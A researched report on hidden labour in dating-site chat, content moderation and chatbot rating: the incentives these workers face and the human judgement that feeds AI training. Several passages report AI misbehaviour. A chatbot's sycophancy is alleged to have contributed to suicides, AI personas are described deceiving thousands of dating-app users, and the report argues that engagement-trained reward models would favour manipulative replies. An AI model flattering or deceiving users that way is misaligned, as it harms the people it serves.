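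The company paid $0.05 per message, and each message had to reach a minimum number of characters. Recruits had to type at least 40 words a minute. A dashboard showed how many messages had been sent, and the company also tracked response time, continuity and user engagement. It could warn operators who fell behind, give them fewer assignments or fire them. Applicants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement before continuing. Asia believed it barred him from telling even his wife, who thought he was answering technical-support tickets.

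404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, based on an interview in Nairobi, adds that he started this work each day after eight hours of labelling pornography, and that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and against such secrecy agreements. He therefore has a stake in the issue, but reporters have independently found very similar working methods.

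A 37-year-old man in London signed up with Texting Factory, a firm Asia also worked for, as part of *‘Please Acknowledge the Dick’* (2023), a joint investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and VICE World News. His first character was a 26-year-old woman. Beside each conversation he saw a file on the user, with details such as his job and marital status, and he had five minutes on a timer to answer. He sent 130 messages and earned €7.85.

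In Ireland, a 19-year-old answered an advertisement for a "freelance customer support representative" at vDesk. According to Beat 102 103, a local radio station summarising a Wired UK report, the interviewer asked how he felt about moderating dating sites, and he expected to deal with harmful content. The job also involved playing invented characters. Qurium (2025), an organisation that investigates online abuse, traced vDesk to the Nexxie Group in Cyprus, which runs a network of dating sites.

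### Who gains from another message

Texting Factory's operators earned about six cents a message, while users paid more than a dollar to send one. Suppose each operator's reply brings another paid message from the user with probability p. A conversation then contains 1/(1 − p) paid messages on average. If p is 90%, the average is ten. If ending every reply with a question raises p to 95%, the average rises to twenty. At a dollar a message, the site's revenue per conversation then rises from $10 to $20, and the operators' combined pay rises from 60 cents to $1.20.

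But those twenty messages may go to several operators. On Texting Factory, the undercover reporter's screen switched to a different user as soon as he sent a message. An operator with a full queue earns six cents for the next reply no matter which user receives it, and gains very little if this particular man writes back. Pay per message then mainly rewards fast typing. When the queue runs short, it also rewards longer conversations, because operators have no work unless users keep writing.

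Besides paying a piece rate, Texting Factory scored operators on how effectively they got men to respond. Messages had to contain at least 75 characters, fit the earlier conversation and end with a question, and operators could lose pay for copying and pasting. In its training materials, the company told them to keep the customer's "interest, curiosity and hope alive" so that he would buy more credits. Other workers, known as pokers, sent sexually explicit opening messages, and if a conversation flagged, the user got a "trigger" message to bring him back.

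Althea, an operator in the Philippines, aimed to send 300 messages a day. At six cents each, she would earn $18, and the men would pay over $300 if each of her messages answered one of theirs. Paula, also in the Philippines, worked up to ten hours a day for the equivalent of $90 to $130 a week, the pay for 1,500 to 2,200 messages at Althea's rate. None of the companies named in the investigation responded to the reporters.

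Chinese dating apps share their revenue with agencies called guilds, which recruit young women as part-time chatters. Huxiu's *起底线上恋爱交友乱象* (2026), an investigation into these apps, gives prices of 0.3 yuan for a text message and 8 yuan for a minute of video. The platform keeps 30% or 40% and the guild gets the rest, so both earn more from longer conversations. One recruiter said the best chatters could make more than 10,000 yuan in a day. Even if a chatter kept the full price of video calls, earning that much would take almost 21 hours, so the figure either includes expensive gifts or is exaggerated.

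The evidence about Dating.com and AmoLatina, both owned by the Malta-based Social Discovery Group, is more contested. *Inside the Matrix* (Shiel, 2026), an investigation for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that AmoLatina's credits cost 40 to 80 cents each, and that a minute of chat takes one credit and an email ten. Some members pay nothing, but AmoLatina's published policy requires them to spend at least eight hours a week online and answer at least 60% of chats within ten minutes. These would be strange requirements for someone casually looking for a partner.

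A man calling himself Robert Wilson said he had earned $400 a month supervising operators who played such members on several of the group's sites. He posted videos of a control panel and said operators' pay depended on how often they communicated with paying users.

Social Discovery Group says it doesn't employ chat operators or models, directly or indirectly, and that everyone on its sites must run their own profile. It describes Wilson as an outside contractor who broke its rules and threatened a disinformation campaign unless it paid him inflated sums. In May 2026 the Russian news outlet Verstka reported that a firm in Georgia, Web Flex, had operators working in shifts on two of the group's sites. The group hired outside investigators and suspended payments to an affiliate. Operators may well have worked on these sites for intermediaries without being on the group's payroll, but it is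 less clear how much the group knew about it.

### What the users wanted

Many users wanted to talk outside the site. An 83-year-old man on Texting Factory told the character he was writing to that he didn't want to message any more and asked for a phone call. The undercover reporter playing the character could not agree to a call, so he replied that she felt safer on the site until they knew each other better. In his article, the reporter called this "emotional manipulation". The reply also met the firm's standards for good work, since it gave the man a reason to keep paying.

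Users in the other investigations made the same request. Maria, a divorced woman of 51 in Cyprus, spent $61,141 on AmoLatina, writing to a man called Dan and two later matches. She wanted a live video call but never got one. When she complained about Dan, the site sent her a recorded video of him on a bench as proof that he was genuine. One of the fathers in Huxiu's investigation had spent more than 50,000 yuan and begged a woman to share her contact details for the messaging app WeChat, without success.

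Social Discovery Group told Shiel that its communication rules protect users from scams and unwanted contact. That is a fair reason for caution with a stranger, but less so after two years of daily messages. A site that charges by the message also loses a customer when she finds a partner and leaves. Rhonda, a widow in Florida, spent nine months on Dating.com with a man who proposed marriage but would never talk to her off the site. She later met someone on Facebook Dating who drove three and a half hours to see her, and she married him.

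Althea told the Bureau that older men were mostly looking for communication, and that some in Britain lived in retirement homes where their families no longer visited. Such a man might think an attentive stranger was worth a dollar a message, and the operator who kept him talking would be giving him what he wanted. But this is an operator's impression, and the men didn't know who was writing to them.

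Guo Feng called the police after his father paid nearly 90,000 yuan to a Chinese app. They came twice but could not open a case because his father insisted that nobody had deceived him. The father may have understood what he was buying and enjoyed it, or he may have been unable to admit an expensive mistake. Journalists tend to hear from people who feel cheated, so their samples are more negative than the customer base as a whole. But a user who still believes in the character has no reason to complain.

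Some sites now admit in their terms that they use invented people. Qurium found that sites in the Nexxie Group had recently added a statement that the company operates fake profiles to enhance the user experience. The sites the Bureau investigated carried disclaimers about entertainment. Texting Factory trained its operators on the assumption that customers knew the characters were fictional, but also told them never to reveal that they were paid to chat. When the Bureau posed as a customer and asked whether the character was real, it was told yes.

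No legal action has yet tested such disclaimers in any of these cases. Michelle Grimmett, a former user, sued DMM Solutions, which provides services to Social Discovery Group's sites, under American racketeering law in 2024. She alleged that fake profiles with photographs of paid models enticed users to buy credits. The court sent the case to arbitration. In July 2026 it was still pending there, and Malta's consumer authority was assessing whether to open a formal investigation. Both matters concern sites that forbid fake profiles.

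Melanie, an Australian, spent $136,000 on Dating.com in seven months. She sued and says she got all of it back in a confidential settlement. In China, five government departments have issued a plan against misconduct by matchmaking services, including fraud. Prosecutors there must still show that a victim paid because of a mistaken belief, which is difficult when the victim denies having been mistaken.

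Publicity had a larger effect on Cupid plc, a British dating company. In 2013 journalists and former employees revealed that staff ran some profiles on its sites to entice users to subscribe. The founder resigned, and the company sold its dating business. Qurium argues that the same practices continued under the new owners.

### Did the chats train AI companions?

Asia came to suspect that his conversations were training his replacement. Users sometimes asked whether he was real, or asked questions that seemed designed to catch a bot. The company recorded his messages and marked each with a code identifying him. By his account, it also tracked which words kept users engaged. It periodically tested whether its operators were human, and during one test he insisted that he was a "real woman" because he was still defending his persona.

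All of this also has an ordinary explanation. People on dating sites have good reason to ask whether a match is real. A company that pays by the message needs to know who wrote each one, and would not want to pay for messages written by a program. Shiel describes browser extensions, sold to operators on dating sites, that offer stock phrases and an autopilot for when the operator is away. A company collecting human conversation to train a model would take the same precautions, so the tests and codes fit either purpose.

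There is good evidence that operators posed as human matches, but not that they posed as bots. Asia wondered whether users had paid for an AI girlfriend and he was playing the machine. 404 Media calls him the human labour behind AI sex bots without expressing that doubt. Its reporter goes further in an extract republished as Digital Humanities Now's *What It’s Like to Be a Data Labeler Training AI*, writing that data labellers are in some cases "pretending to be AI, in order to train AI", but he names no company or model there. Brown is more careful in *Are NSFW AI Companions Actually Just Exploited Workers in Developing Countries?*, pointing out that no direct evidence links the well-known companion services Replika or Character.AI to this kind of labour. It is also not known which sites Asia's messages appeared on.

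Proving that the chats were used to train AI would require something like a contract that let a provider reuse or sell them, an admission by a developer, or a dataset containing operators' messages. Neither Asia's testimony nor the investigations of the other firms include any of these.

The records would be usable for training because each operator's message is already labeled by whether the user wrote back. A reward model fitted to those labels would probably score the reporter's excuse about feeling safer on the site higher than an honest message saying that no call would ever happen. But a man who writes back after such an excuse may do so because he still expects the call. A developer might still describe training on his reply as learning from users, since the label comes from what the user did and not from a paid rater. Imitation learning would have a similar result, because operators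 had to write in a way that kept users hoping.

But providers may no longer need their operators' old chats. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that Anthropic uncovered a studio in China running more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users. The app was advertised as fully human, but three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired people mainly for video calls. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which had interacted with 25,000 people.

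*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), a study of romance scams, found that routine conversation made up 87% of the scammers' labour and that scammers already used language models widely. In a week-long experiment, participants trusted an AI agent more than human operators and complied with 46% of the agent's requests and 18% of the humans'. Companies can evidently automate much of this work with existing language models, so a companion bot that writes like Asia has not necessarily learned from him.

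## Content moderators scored on agreement with an auditor

Facebook's contracted moderators decided which posts broke its rules. They earned the same hourly wage whatever they decided, unlike chat operators on dating sites, who are rewarded for keeping users in conversation. But the moderators could lose their jobs if auditors disagreed with them too often. A classifier trained on their decisions would mostly learn the company's preferences, as its auditors understood them.

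*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), published by the technology site The Verge, is the best account of this system. Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of the contractor Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people moderated posts. The interviewees had all signed secrecy agreements, so he gave them pseudonyms.

### From a post to a score

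Suppose someone reports a post that says autistic people should be sterilised, and it reaches a moderator whom Newton calls Miguel. He finds it offensive but leaves it up, because Facebook's rules at the time did not protect autistic people the way they protected races and genders. He would have removed the same sentence about men.

When Miguel removes a post, he must also choose the rule it broke. The wrong choice counts against him even if the post deserved removal. He spends less than 30 seconds on each post and handles up to 400 a day. He can ask a more experienced colleague for help, but this takes time, and managers want an explanation when his daily count falls into the 200s.

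Miguel makes about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook randomly picks 50 or 60 of them for a second Cognizant employee to audit. Facebook staff check some of the auditor's rulings. The audit produces Miguel's accuracy score. Facebook told its contractor firms to put this score above everything else and set a target of 95%. Cognizant usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92% in early 2019.

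Fifty decisions are too few to measure one person's accuracy well. Three errors lower the score to 94%, which is below the target. If auditors would disagree with 3% of all the decisions a moderator makes, chance alone would put him below the target in about one week out of five. A moderator who matched Cognizant's average of 92% would miss it in more than three weeks out of four.

Moderators who fell below 95% risked dismissal. Cognizant first gave them coaching and a remedial course, though three former moderators said this was often a pretext for getting rid of people. Moderators could also appeal against an error, which they called "getting the point back". In the short term the auditor decided what counted as an error, so it made sense to appeal every time. By 2019 an experienced colleague had to approve each appeal before the auditor saw it.

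An auditor whom Newton calls Randy said that five or six times in a year, a moderator confronted him in the car park and tried to frighten him into changing a ruling. He began bringing a gun to work. Cognizant said that bringing the gun violated its policy and that managers would have intervened if they had known. If such threats ever worked, the changed ruling would have counted as agreement in the moderator's score.

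### Where the right answers came from

A moderator and an auditor could disagree simply because they had read different instructions. The highest-ranking instructions were Facebook's community guidelines, which had a public version and a longer internal one. By 2019, the internal version included 15,000 words of commentary on difficult questions. Moderators also discussed hard cases among themselves and sometimes settled on the wrong answer. Facebook issued new guidance almost daily, often on Workplace, its social network for offices.

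Workplace ranked posts by engagement, so old guidance could appear above new. During events such as the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed.

Cognizant's managers discouraged moderators from taking questions to Facebook, apparently because they feared annoying the client, and sometimes made up rules. For example, the guidelines did not explicitly prohibit images of erotic choking, so a team leader announced that they could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin.

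### Predicting the auditor

"Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. If he and the auditor both let through an obvious offer to sell heroin, his decision counts as correct.

Suppose Miguel thinks the auditor would remove a certain post with probability a. He keeps his point with probability a if he removes the post and 1 − a if he leaves it up, so he is more likely to keep it by removing the post whenever a is above one half. His own opinion of the post matters only as a clue to the auditor's. If he has read a new instruction to leave up a video, but thinks 70% of auditors have seen only the old instruction to remove it, he does best by removing it.

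Having to choose a reason for removal can lead a moderator to leave up a post that he expects the auditor to remove. Suppose Miguel expects the auditor to leave a post up with probability 40%, remove it as hate speech with probability 35%, and remove it as bullying with probability 25%. The auditor will probably remove it. But if a wrong reason lowers Miguel's score as much as a wrong decision, his best answer is to leave it up, because that is more likely to match the auditor's answer than removing it for either reason.

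Careless moderators can also score well. A policy manager at the Phoenix site told Newton that most of what moderators reviewed was mild, and that people often reported things just because they didn't want to see them. If nine in ten reported posts broke no rule, a moderator who left every post up without reading it would score 90%, close to Cognizant's average. Managers would presumably notice someone who never removed anything, but they might miss someone who stopped reading posts for the last hour of a shift.

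Most of the time, though, moderators can predict a careful auditor's decision by applying the rules. Facebook also checked the auditors' work, so they had a reason to predict what its staff would say. Scoring moderators this way is a reasonable way to teach thousands of people one company's view. It fails when the auditor is wrong about a post, because a moderator who knows better loses a point for making the right decision.

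### Pay and psychological harm

Moderators in Phoenix earned $15 an hour, $4 more than Arizona's minimum wage. That came to $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee received $240,000 in salary, bonuses and stock. Besides their ordinary breaks, moderators had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day to recover from disturbing posts. Several described panic attacks or other symptoms of trauma. Randy, who left after about a year, was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

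Some employees also began to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing. One auditor tried to convince colleagues that the Earth was flat. Newton does not link these beliefs to particular decisions, but they are an unusual hazard for training data because the material was changing its labellers' judgement.

A Facebook spokeswoman said that these stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. The company said it paid contractors at least 20% above the minimum wage and provided full health benefits and more mental health support than most call centres. During an official visit, five moderators who had volunteered to speak told Newton, with their manager sitting beside them, that they felt safe and supported. After the article appeared, Facebook promised "a rigorous and regular compliance and audit process" for its contractor firms, according to The Verge.

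Newton's follow-up that June covered Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, which had 800 moderators. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, a local newspaper, reported that Facebook's accuracy target was 98% and that Tampa, at 92%, was its worst-performing site in North America. A 98% target allows one error in 50 audited decisions.

A local radio station, WCVU (2019), mistakenly described the 92% as the share of bad posts that the site filtered out. The score measured moderators' agreement with an auditor, on decisions to leave posts up as well as to remove them. WCVU also reported that three former moderators had broken their secrecy agreements to describe a filthy workplace, and that a moderator, Keith Utley, had suffered a heart attack on the job and died. Newton reported in *A Facebook content moderation vendor is quitting the business* (2019) that Cognizant decided that October to stop moderating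 content.

### From decisions to a classifier

Each moderator's decision links a post to a verdict and a reason, so it can be used to train a classifier. If moderators disagree about similar posts, the classifier's prediction approaches the share of moderators who would remove such a post. The company then chooses a threshold. It might automatically remove posts with predictions above 95% and send less certain ones to a person.

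Pooling decisions from many sites would dilute rules invented at one site, such as the rule about choking. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators worldwide in 2019. If all 1,000 in Phoenix left such an image up and the other 14,000 removed it, the classifier would predict removal with a probability of about 93%. But a mistake in guidance that Facebook sent to every site would affect nearly all the labels.

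Meta, Facebook's parent company, writes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people "train the AI," design the policies and monitor the results. It doesn't specify there whether those who train the AI are contractors or its own staff. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta had switched from Google's Gemini to a model of its own trained on human moderators' decisions. If that is right, earlier audit scores may have helped shape the labels, since moderators made their decisions with an auditor in mind.

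### What the classifiers caught

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that by the end of 2019 he expected to have trained its systems to detect "the vast majority of problematic content". But according to an article in the AI Incident Database, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to The Wall Street Journal showed that, as of March 2021, posts that AI removed accounted for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech and 0.6% of views of material that was violent or incited violence.

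A senior engineer put the figure for hate speech at 2% in 2019. PYMNTS's *Can AI Police Facebook?* quotes him as writing that Facebook might never have a model that caught "even a majority of integrity harms", especially in sensitive areas.

Facebook replied with much higher figures. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reports Facebook's statement that AI accounted for more than 97% of the hateful or dangerous content it dealt with, up from a fraction in 2016. Both claims can be true because they are based on different totals. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages. If software removes 40 and user reports lead to the removal of one more, software accounts for almost 98% of removals, but 959 messages remain on the platform.

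Facebook also said that hate speech made up less than 1% of what people viewed, and that this share had nearly halved over three quarters. This is a better answer to the critics because it concerns what users see. It is also compatible with the internal figures, since a company can reduce views of a post by ranking it lower in feeds without removing it. Removal figures alone may therefore understate what the software did.

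### Sama's labels for OpenAI

OpenAI borrowed the social networks' method to make ChatGPT safer. An earlier model, GPT-3, tended to produce violent and racist remarks because it had learned from internet text. To build a classifier that could detect such text, OpenAI began sending passages in November 2021 to Sama, a San Francisco firm with employees in Kenya. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME, is based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

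About three dozen people in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a detector it built into ChatGPT and helped remove toxic text from training data. These operators' judgements therefore almost certainly trained a system, but there is no comparable evidence for the operators behind nate or the dating sites.

Most workers were junior, with a basic salary of about $170 a month and a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. They also earned commission if they met targets for accuracy and speed. After tax, they took home at least $1.32 an hour, rising to $1.44 if they exceeded every target, so commission could add only about 9%. More senior workers, who checked the labels, could earn up to $2 an hour. The accuracy targets probably rewarded agreement with these checkers, as the Phoenix score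 rewarded agreement with an auditor, although Perrigo does not describe the formula.

Sama disputed several of these points.

| | Perrigo's sources | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

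Sama would not say which jobs paid towards the top of its range. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

The number of passages per shift matters for the labels as well as for the workers. Some passages had about 100 words and others well over 1,000. A worker has just over two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. Most adults need about four minutes to read 1,000 words, so at the faster pace a worker with many long passages would have to skim, and might miss the sentence that should have decided the label.

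OpenAI valued the work at about $150,000, which allows a rough check of the two rates. At $12.50 an hour, that would buy 12,000 hours, or about 1,300 shifts. Workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages in that time at Sama's rate, or 200,000 to 330,000 at the rate they reported. Perrigo writes that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. But several people may have labelled the same passage, and workers may not have reached the target of 250 every day.

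The workers also had to settle questions their instructions did not cover. In March 2022 one of them was labelling an explicit story in which a character does not consent at first but later responds willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether this counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment, so the label used to train the detector may have been her guess.

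All four workers told Perrigo that the job had left mental scars. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, and said it did so because OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Employees said their managers also cited a recent TIME article about Sama's treatment of its Facebook moderators. Most of the team moved to lower-paid work, and others lost their jobs.

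### Meta replaces its moderators

In January 2025 Meta announced that Community Notes, which users write, would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States. It also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. It said it would scan automatically only for serious violations and wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones.

Changes like these make old labels out of date. A moderator's correct decision to remove a post in 2024 may have become a wrong training example by 2025. The company can relabel old posts or, if it uses a large language model, put the new rule in the model's instructions. With instructions, the company can impose its preferences more directly than by scoring thousands of moderators, and old decisions matter less.

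Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely more on AI for moderation, but that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It planned to use fewer outside moderators from companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams and cut errors by more than 60%, according to daily.dev's summary.

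In June the Financial Times reported, citing four people with knowledge of the plan, that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests Meta used to send to people, and that human review of some kinds of content could fall by more than 90% by the end of the year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) repeats these figures and adds that Meta hoped to save billions of dollars a year. Some accounts, such as OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), instead give 90% as the target for all moderation on Facebook and Instagram.

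Employees told The Guardian in November that the result was "a mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk by half, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content, and found 10% more violations.

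Both accounts may be accurate. An average over all posts can improve while results get worse in languages with few posts, and employees who handle complaints see mostly the failures. Meta would have to publish results by language to settle the question.

### TikTok's moderators in Berlin

Moderators at TikTok's Berlin office watched 800 to 1,000 videos a day, according to Jacobin's *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (2025). Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that is about half a minute per video. Sarah Tegge, a moderator there, said that sleeping problems were practically an occupational hazard and that people lasted three or four years on average.

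In 2025 TikTok decided to close the department, which covered the German-speaking countries, and give its work to AI and contractor firms. The plan put about 150 jobs at risk, including some held by staff who worked with livestream creators. On July 23 the employees held a one-day strike, which heise online's *Berlin* called the first at a social network in Germany. Their union, ver.di, wanted TikTok to negotiate a collective agreement, but TikTok refused.

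A second one-day strike followed that month, and in September the moderators went on strike for four days. Lomax (2025) reported in *Germany's TikTok moderators laid off for AI demand compensation* that they wanted severance pay worth three years' wages and longer notice periods. According to a Guardian report preserved in News Sniffer's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI*, TikTok argued that its technology also reduces the number of harmful videos people have to watch. This benefits moderators who keep their jobs. The union's side worried that the contractors taking over the remaining work would have less access to mental health support.

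The strikers' slogan, quoted in the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany*, was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!" Heise online also reported that the German moderators had trained the AI now taking their jobs. The claim is plausible, since years of decisions on German videos would be well suited to training a German classifier. But the public evidence is mostly statements by the union and its members, and it does not establish which decisions TikTok used or how much they improved the model. TikTok could settle this by describing its training data.

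Moderators may also have known little about how their employers would use their decisions. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports that moderators for both companies spent years looking at the worst content on social media, and that nobody told them what the work was for.

TikTok has since made similar cuts elsewhere. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026 it cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore, and The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) cites reports of layoffs in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. In August 2026 it was cutting 250 jobs in the United States and preparing to close its Nashville office, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs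 that affected hundreds of TikTok and Meta workers in Ireland and Spain as the companies turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere.

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and automated systems made over 97% of the removals. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports this alongside former moderator Lynda Ouazar's statement that people catch what the algorithm misses. The remaining removals, just under 3%, could still be more than five million videos. The 97% figure also excludes videos that moderators watched and decided to keep, so it doesn't show how much of moderation as a whole is automated.

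### Consistency and users' interests

The usual defence of scoring moderators on agreement is that users should get equal treatment. Suppose a fifth of moderators would remove a certain joke. If two users post it and different moderators review the posts, the chance that only one post is removed is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If audits persuade most of the stricter moderators to allow the joke, so that only one in twenty would still remove it, the chance falls to 9.5%. This is an improvement for users, who can't choose their moderator. Consistency also makes the rules easier to learn.

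Meta makes a similar argument for its AI. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* quotes the company's March announcement, which said that AI helps it apply human judgement "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". A single model should treat identical posts in much the same way, and it doesn't get tired or threaten the auditor.

But the audits could instead have led 95% of the moderators to remove the joke. Two users who posted it would then be just as likely to get equal treatment, and the moderators' scores would be just as high. The audit measures how uniformly moderators apply a rule, not which outcome is better for users. Users may also disagree about that, since one person wants to post the joke and another wants never to see it.

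Agreement can also hide errors that moderators and auditors share. Both may miss slang for a drug, or mistake harmless African American English for abuse. If their errors were independent, the auditor would catch most of the moderator's. Shared training and instructions make their errors more alike, which raises the score.

Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes has the same difficulty, because someone must decide what counts as a mistake. If people were wrong about 8% of posts, as Cognizant's 2019 score would suggest, the AI would be wrong about 7%. But if Meta's auditors supplied the right answers, that 7% is how often the AI disagreed with them. The AI would then be marked correct for leaving up the post about autistic people if the auditors, applying the 2019 rules, also left it up.

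## The people who rate Google's and OpenAI's chatbots

People who rate a chatbot's answers follow rules, as content moderators do, but unlike moderators they often have to decide what the user wanted before they can judge whether an answer was good. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to do this with real ChatGPT conversations, under the code name Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, describes the project based on instruction guides, Slack channels, users' prompts and conversations with someone who works on them.

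### Guessing what the user wants

A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and reads what a real user typed, sometimes with the whole conversation. The reviewer then summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and rates and criticises several replies from ChatGPT. *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the reviewer gets four replies, marks at least three passages in each and explains why they work or don't. The reviewer then scores each reply from 1 (useless) to 7 (could hardly be better).

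The summary is a guess, because the reviewer can't ask the user what she wants. Suppose a user writes, "My landlord has kept my deposit," and 70% of the people who write this want an explanation of their rights, while 30% want a letter to send the landlord. A careful reviewer with no other information will write down the likelier wish every time and score the explanation higher. A model trained on those scores would explain the law to everyone, and 30% of users would have to ask again.

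Writing the guess down is still useful because a low score alone could mean either that the reviewer misread the question or that the answer was bad. A colleague who can see the summary can tell which. OpenAI could also use the summaries to find prompts that reviewers understood differently, though it is not public whether it does.

Above some prompts, reviewers see a "user memories summary" that helps them with the guess. It covers what the person has used ChatGPT for before and occasionally where they live. If the tenant had asked for three letters of complaint last month, a reviewer would probably guess that she wanted a fourth. The same details also make her easier to recognise. OpenAI leaves out usernames and runs conversations through a filter meant to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes.

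Some of the users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation. The person who works with the prompts did not think users would imagine a contractor reading them. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that this may happen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who opt in.

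Four contractors whom Meta hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier told Business Insider that they saw unredacted personal data more often in Meta projects than in similar work for other companies. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, relays their account of people who talked to Meta's chatbots as they would to friends or lovers, and sent selfies and explicit photos. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but allows access to certain personal information in projects on personalisation.

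That exception makes some sense, since nobody can judge whether an answer suits a particular person without knowing something about her. But it also means that the projects best placed to learn a user's own preferences are the ones that expose the most about her. It is not known how Meta paid these reviewers or what it told them to reward.

### Warm, but not too warm

According to one of the Lily guides, replies should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance" and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Many of the reported rules concern manner. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) lists condescension, excessive emojis, "AI-speak" and sycophancy among the faults reviewers look for. ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to"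 or tell a user "I know what that's like".

Reviewers pay less attention to accuracy than the guide's definition implies. They flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade whether a reply is correct, which suggests that OpenAI has other people checking facts. A pleasant, well-organised reply with a subtle error could therefore earn a 7. The damage depends on how OpenAI combines these scores with any fact-checkers' results, which it has not explained.

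OpenAI has its own reasons for its rule against flattery. Several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. The rule may also correct for a bias among reviewers, because people who rate answers by taste can reward agreement without noticing. For users who enjoy flattery, the rule replaces what they want at that moment with what OpenAI thinks is good for them, though OpenAI is probably right in this case.

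Even so, the guide leaves reviewers to decide much of how warm a response should be. If a user's dog has died, "I know what that's like" breaks the rules, but a bare list of pet crematoria is too cold. One reviewer complained that the instructions constantly change and frequently contradict each other. When two rules conflict, a reviewer has the same reason as a Facebook moderator to choose the one that the person checking the work probably has in mind.

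Time pressure appears to matter less for OpenAI's reviewers. In *AI Contractors Shouldn't Use AI to Evaluate AI Model, Says AI Company* (Dellinger, 2026), the reviewer who called the work "very rote" reported earning more than $50 an hour. Hourly pay doesn't directly reward rushing. OpenAI may also set quotas or time limits that push reviewers to hurry, but none has come to light.

### Fired for using AI

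A week later Cox published a follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, based on further documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. All three said they were not allowed to use AI for the work. Two said people had lost their jobs for doing so, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP".

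When a contractor copies a rating from a chatbot, it goes into the data as a person's judgement. If a contractor uses ChatGPT to rate ChatGPT, OpenAI is paying a person for ratings its own product generated. Contractors who ask the same chatbot will also get much the same answer, so their mistakes won't cancel out. Developers sometimes use AI raters on purpose, but then they know which labels came from AI.

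The practice is at least three years old. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) interviewed a Kenyan annotator who ran several accounts and had ChatGPT rate another chatbot's replies on seven criteria. He finished $10 tasks in minutes and said he got high marks for quality. One would expect piece-rate pay to encourage this, and the quality scoring either did not detect ChatGPT's help or rated its answers highly.

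One of Cox's contractors had used AI, seemingly out of boredom, and shared an apparent termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor described feeling no joy in the job and said, "I just needed a little boost."

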